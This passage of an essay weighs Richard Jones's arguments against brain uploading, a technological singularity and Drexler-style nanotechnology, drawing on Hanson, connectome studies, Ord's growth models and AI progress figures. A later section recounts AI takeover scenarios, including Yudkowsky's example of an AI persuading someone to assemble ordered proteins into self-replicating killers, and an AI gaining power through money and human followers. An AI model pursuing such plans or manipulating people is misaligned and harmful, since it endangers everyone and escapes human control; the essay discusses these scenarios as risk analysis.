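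Jones concluded that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule, not the neuron or synapse. A protein can act as a logic gate, speeding up a reaction only when a certain chemical has attached to it. The reaction's product can then switch another protein on or off. The biologist Dennis Bray described such circuits in 1995, and single-celled organisms use them to find food and avoid poisons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical signals. A full description of a brain would therefore have to include the number, locations and states of the relevant molecules. Jones (2016) wrote in *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer* that no conceivable increase in computer power would allow a simulation at that level.

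The step from measuring molecules to simulating each one is weaker than the rest of the argument. If a patch of membrane has N channels, each open with probability p, the number open at any moment fluctuates by a fraction of about:

√((1 − p)/(pN))

If each channel has a 50% chance of being open, the number of open channels fluctuates by about 1% in a patch of 10,000 channels and by about 32% in a patch of 10. An average is accurate enough for the large patch. The small patch also needs a random term, but not a model of every atom. A simulation might therefore need molecular measurements without having to include molecular detail at every step.

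Jones's last argument, that uploading may be impossible in principle, is the most speculative. Molecules in cells move randomly, and he traces that randomness to quantum fluctuations in the forces between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that some events may be unpredictable because no one can know or copy certain quantum states left over from the early universe. If such states affect the brain through those forces, no computer could exactly reproduce the brain's decisions. Jones offers this conclusion "only very tentatively" and does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

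A commenter on the post replied that this would show only that an upload needs the right kind of hardware. Also, if brains are truly random, even an atom-for-atom duplicate would sometimes choose differently from the original, so a fair test would be whether the copy makes the same choices with the same probabilities. An upload that used ordinary random numbers might pass that test.

### Hanson's reply

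The economist Robin Hanson gave the most direct reply. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human minds. Jones reviewed it on Soft Machines and added the objection that ems are supposed to learn, so they would need an accurate model of how a brain changes as well as a snapshot of its molecules.

Hanson first answered that Jones was offering generic scepticism, and said he would rather trust brain scientists. Jones complained on Twitter that this was an argument from authority, and pointed to more than 4,000 words of technical argument in his 2014 post. Hanson then addressed the details in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

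He mainly argues that evolution does design things, often in modules. Organs have separate jobs, and the body uses one main kind of muscle for many purposes. A brain processes signals, so evolution must have kept those signals fairly separate from other processes in its cells. Copying a brain would mean finding the few variables that carry the signals and learning how each part turns inputs into outputs, and most of the molecular detail would not matter.

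Hanson also thought that Jones's argument from molecules would apply equally to bones, lungs and muscles, which engineers can model without tracking each molecule. About 200,000 people already had artificial ears that replaced a biological signal processor. Hanson said that randomness is easy to simulate, and that some computer chips can rewire their own logic, much as a brain changes its connections. He also said that most people who expect ems expect the scans to record a good deal of chemistry.

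Hanson is right that a digital layer can exist without a designer. Evolution produced the ribosome, which reads a genetic message in separate three-letter units. His answer on randomness is also good, unless the speculation about quantum states is correct.

Hanson's example of artificial ears is less convincing. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve, and the patient's brain learns to interpret the new signals. The implant does not have to preserve what a particular ear has learned, whereas an upload has to preserve a lifetime of memories. The rewirable chip example has a similar weakness, because engineers know exactly which settings the chip can change, while neuroscientists are still working out which changes in a synapse matter and what rules they follow. By allowing for chemical scans, Hanson accepts part of Jones's point that a wiring diagram is not enough, but they still disagree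 about how much chemistry a copy would need.

### What the maps can predict

Experiments on small brains have begun to answer that question. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons communicate through neuropeptides, small molecules that can travel between cells not connected by a synapse.

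This supports Jones's claim that a connectome is not sufficient. But the team's table of measured responses, which contained no molecular detail, predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The table is close to the input-output description that Hanson recommended.

Modellers have had more success with the fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in one female fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a simulation from that wiring in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The only chemical information in the model was a prediction of which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, each neuron releases.

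When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a circuit for cleaning the antennae. Jones's 2014 argument gave little reason to expect such simple model neurons to do so well. The model left out neuropeptides, direct electrical connections between cells, and learning. It also started with no neural activity, although a living brain is always active.

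Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing settings differently in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a model from the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, leaving the properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified. They then estimated those properties by training the model to detect motion, as one would train an artificial neural network. The results agreed with recordings of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. So researchers can sometimes infer properties that Jones said they would have to measure at each synapse. The method worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for, so it is not available for recovering someone's memory of a particular afternoon.

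*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) presents the largest map of mouse cortex. The team recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then killed the animal and mapped a cubic millimetre of its brain containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. As Jones expected, the detailed mapping still required a dead brain. A human brain is over a million times larger than the mapped volume. Because the recording and the map came from the same animal, researchers can check directly how far wiring explains activity.

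The fly and mouse results support Hanson's view of how much molecular detail a useful simulation needs, but they provide much less evidence about copying an individual. Shiu's model gives all its neurons the same basic electrical properties and predicts how flies in general taste and groom. A harder test would be to train an animal, map its brain after death and work out from the map what it had learned.

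## The singularity and rapid progress in AI

Jones's case against nanobots and uploading leaves open whether AI alone could cause a singularity. He took up that question in mid-2015 in the Soft Machines post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, starting with the word "singularity".

### Growth that reaches infinity

Futurists borrowed "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined. The function 1/(5 − t), for example, grows without limit as t approaches 5. Kurzweil's forecasts rely on exponential growth like that of Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Jones pointed out that exponential growth never becomes infinite.

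He gave the example of engineers who have to make a machine 20% better every year. As long as they succeed, the machine's quality, x, has a constant proportional growth rate, which is its growth per year as a fraction of its current level:

dx/dt = 0.2x, so x = e^(0.2t)

A singularity needs a proportional growth rate that keeps rising. Suppose a second quantity, y, also starts at 1 and grows at 20% a year, but its rate rises in proportion to its level. The rate is then 40% when y is 2 and 100% when y is 5:

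dy/dt = 0.2y², so y = 1/(1 − 0.2t)

After one year x is 1.22 and y is 1.25, so the two are hard to tell apart. After four years x is 2.2 and y is 5. After five years x is 2.7 and y is infinite.

Jones thought technological progress could accelerate, because engineers use fast computers to design faster ones. But chips also become harder to improve as their parts shrink, so the outcome depends on whether tools improve faster than problems get harder. He noted that growth sped up in the first industrial revolution and then settled at a higher rate. He also thought it made no sense to describe technology as a whole with a single number, because chips, drugs and steam turbines improve at very different rates.

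Economists have a model of the contest between tools and problems. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers apply it to AI systems that design their own successors:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the amount of research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, L is the total research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher if new ideas quickly become harder to find. If AI does all the research, L is the available computing power multiplied by A. With fixed computing power, and the constants combined as k, the equation becomes:

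dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

A reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β, and grows exponentially if they are equal. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 20% a year, it becomes infinite after 25 years when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If β is 0.8 instead, growth is slower than exponential and there is no singularity. Jones therefore asked the right question in 2015, but the answer depends on λ and β, which are hard to measure.

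Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. An infinity in a model usually means that some other process takes over first. Jones made the same point with an example from his own field. The physicist Sam Edwards treated polymer molecules as wiggly at every scale, which produced infinities in his equations. Real polymers are made of atoms, so they stop being wiggly at the atomic scale, and the theory works well at larger scales. Jones's mathematical objection therefore applies to people who take the word "singularity" literally, but not to forecasts of very rapid change.

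### Very fast growth without a singularity

Ord shows that a growth rate can rise for ever without producing a singularity. If a system improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually overtakes any exponential but is finite at every date. A commenter on Jones's post had made a similar point about Kurzweil's law of accelerating technology. The commenter took the law to be an exponential of an exponential, which would also be finite at every date.

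Ord's main condition concerns the generation time, his term for how long an AI system takes to produce an improved successor. Each round of improvement adds a finite amount, so infinite growth by a given date needs infinitely many rounds before it. This requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite. But if building a new chip can never take less than a month, there is no singularity. Growth settles into one doubling a month, which is still a 4,096-fold increase every year.

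Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, take seconds, but training a new model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. He also warns that AI progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

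### Current growth figures

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The monthly growth rate has therefore risen from about 10% to about 21%.

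That is the kind of increase Jones said a singularity would need, but it may have happened only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already put growth at about ten times a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. The rate may have jumped to a higher level and stayed there, as in Jones's account of the industrial revolution. The comparison is rough because METR had to add longer tasks to its tests as models improved. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

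Ord also doubts that time horizons are the right thing to measure. They resemble the average time a machine runs between failures. A system that fails on one task in 100 lasts about 100 tasks on average, and one that fails on one in 1,000 lasts ten times longer. A model that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to do other kinds of work.

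Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a gap between generations of chips. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures of what models can do, at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

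These figures support Jones's view that no single number describes technology, since AI skills have been improving faster while growth in chip sales has slowed. But they cannot settle whether a singularity is coming because, as Ord notes, growth over a limited period does not show what an equation will do later. For example, x and y above looked almost the same after a year. The generation time would be more useful, and Ord suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report it.

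### Whether AI could build Drexler's machines

In 2015 Jones wrote that singularitarians hoped or feared true AI would bring the sustained acceleration they expected, and added only, "We shall see." About ten years later, he wrote on Soft Machines that "no-one can doubt the huge progress" in AI, though people could disagree about whether it was leading to superhuman AI. But he doubted that such an AI would rescue molecular nanotechnology if the design was wrong.

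AI has made its most striking recent advances in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer without anyone having to build anything. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day.

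In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Pushmeet Kohli describes two of Google DeepMind's successes in the physical sciences. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME predicts which crystals will be stable. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. No similar data exist for diamond gears, because nobody has made one. GNoME is more encouraging for Drexler's supporters because it was trained largely on quantum-mechanical calculations. Jones asked for calculations of that kind in the first of his six challenges, and AI could do them for far more parts than people could. Someone would still have to make the most promising parts and test them.

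In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that such bottlenecks largely determine how much AI speeds up a field. If laboratory work that AI cannot speed up takes half of a project's time, doing the rest instantly only doubles the pace. If it takes a tenth of the time, the pace rises tenfold. Atom-by-atom construction is probably nearer the first case for now, because the Ottawa team has to position a microscope for each reaction. AI could also shorten the laboratory work itself by running the microscopes and choosing the next experiment.

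A more basic limit of Jones's claim about design is that a capable AI would not have to build machines from diamond gears. If Jones is right that soft machines are better, the AI could work that out and build those instead. His argument makes it less likely that AI will deliver Drexler's machines on Kurzweil's schedule, but it does not rule out AI speeding up the soft nanotechnology that Jones favours.

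### Grey goo and AI takeover

The same reasoning applies to the dangers. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that artificial plants could crowd out real ones and that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a passage Freitas quotes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. Jones told readers of Physics World in 2004 to stop worrying about this grey goo. He argued that people could make it only by designing a form of life better suited to the Earth than existing life. He called that unrealistic for the next 20 years and probably for much longer, and no one did it in those 20 years.

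Drexler no longer defends the scenario either. He called it "an obsolete distraction" in a Times Higher Education article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, and quoted a newspaper report that he was more worried about powerful weapons that do not copy themselves.

Jones's argument from evolution is a good argument against the idea that a machine could outcompete all life, but a much weaker one against the idea that a machine could do great harm. Evolution has prepared organisms for the threats their ancestors faced, but a new virus can kill millions of people without being better adapted than they are, because their immune systems have never encountered it.

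This matters for scenarios in which an AI uses nanotechnology to take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gave a well-known example in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In it, an AI sends DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a simple factory, which builds better machines and eventually diamondoid bacteria that spread through the air and kill everyone.

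This scenario runs into Jones's sixth challenge, because nobody has shown how protein machines could build diamond ones. But the AI could skip the diamond machines, and Jones wrote in 2004 that adapting the molecular machines found in cells was the most likely way to achieve radical nanotechnology soon. An AI that could design a dangerous virus would not need to solve any of his six challenges, though it would still need laboratory work and human or robotic help.

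An AI with access to computers, money and people who follow its instructions could gain power without nanotechnology. Ord lists several dangers of AI systems that improve their successors, and none depends on molecular machines. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, one company could gain a decisive lead over its rivals, and an AI with harmful goals could pass them on to every later system.

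Jones has written very little about misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. Under the Soft Machines post *Transhumanism has never been modern*, a commenter suggested that an AI might wipe out humanity because people were in the way of its paper-clip production. Jones replied that such AIs were not at the top of his list of worries, but put off explaining why. Many years later, in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, he observed that people used to assume a true artificial general intelligence would have motivations that might or might not match human priorities. He did not say how likely a mismatch was or how anyone might prevent it. His work weakens takeover scenarios that depend on diamond machines, but does not address the rest of the case for AI risk.

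### The history of transhumanism

Jones also makes a historical criticism in *Transhumanism has never been modern*, where he traced the movement's ideas through two groups of thinkers, one of which was the British scientific left between the world wars. The biologist Julian Huxley, a member of that group, coined the word "transhumanism". In 1929 the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people improving their bodies step by step until humanity became a cloud of atoms communicating by radiation, or perhaps turned entirely into light.

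The other group was Russian. The 19th-century philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov thought people had a religious duty to master every atom in nature, so they could reassemble their dead ancestors and settle them on other worlds. He strongly influenced Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocketry. Fyodorov's plan resembles Kurzweil's forecast quite closely, since both include complete control of matter and victory over death.

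Jones thinks the Christian belief in a coming age of peace and plenty on Earth lies behind both groups' ideas. He emphasizes Joachim of Fiore, a 12th-century abbot who taught that history had to pass through three ages and that the last was about to begin. The historian Norman Cohn thought this idea led, through Hegel and Marx, to modern theories of historical inevitability. Jones thinks the title of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* echoes it. The connection between Joachim and Kurzweil is mostly a resemblance, unlike the documented link between Fyodorov and Tsiolkovsky.

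Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, accepted most of this history and said he had long considered transhumanism a religious movement. Jones acknowledged that the origin of a belief does not show that it is false. He wrote that many good ideas came from religious thought, and that people had looked silly for expecting to fly until someone did it. His answer to a bold forecast was "show me". He thought the religious background mattered because it encouraged wishful thinking and technological determinism, the belief that technology will develop in a fixed direction whatever people choose. He argued that this belief can even slow progress, since people have less reason to work for something they consider inevitable.

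David Wood, a transhumanist, replied in the comments that determinists were a vocal part of the movement but not the dominant one. The FAQ on the website of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, covered existential risks and uncertain futures at length. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg also discussed what was possible far more than what was inevitable. Wood added that treating a movement as bound by its past was also determinism. Prisco said that he and like-minded transhumanists made plans rather than predictions.

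Jones conceded that there was "some justice" in Wood's complaint but defended his focus on Kurzweil, as he had to Anissimov in 2008. His reason this time was that Kurzweil sold more books and got more attention than subtler writers. That is a good reason to criticise Kurzweil, who has described radical life extension as inevitable, but it does not justify calling the whole movement determinist.

Jones returned to the movement's influence in his review of *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book by the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker about the beliefs of Silicon Valley's leaders. In 2005 Jones had spoken at a Foresight Institute meeting in San Francisco, where the audience included internet millionaires and the occasional congressman. Twenty years later, he wrote, people with similar beliefs had hundreds of billions of dollars and direct influence on the American government. He agreed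 with Becker that fear of death was an important motive, and that definitions of artificial general intelligence had become slippery. But he was less dismissive of large language models than Becker, and thought they could have a big economic effect, for example by speeding up programming.

The review also repeats the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument that extreme visions of the future distract people from the problems new technologies are already causing. That is a reasonable worry about priorities, but it does not show that the extreme outcomes are unlikely. Jones had made a sharper political charge in his e-book, where he wrote that one could argue transhumanism was the "state religion of Californian techno-neoliberalism" and served to justify the power of those who already had it. Carrico (2015), a critic of transhumanism whose work Jones drew on, quoted the passage with approval.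 Prisco saw some truth in the charge, but answered that other people were using the same technologies to take power back.
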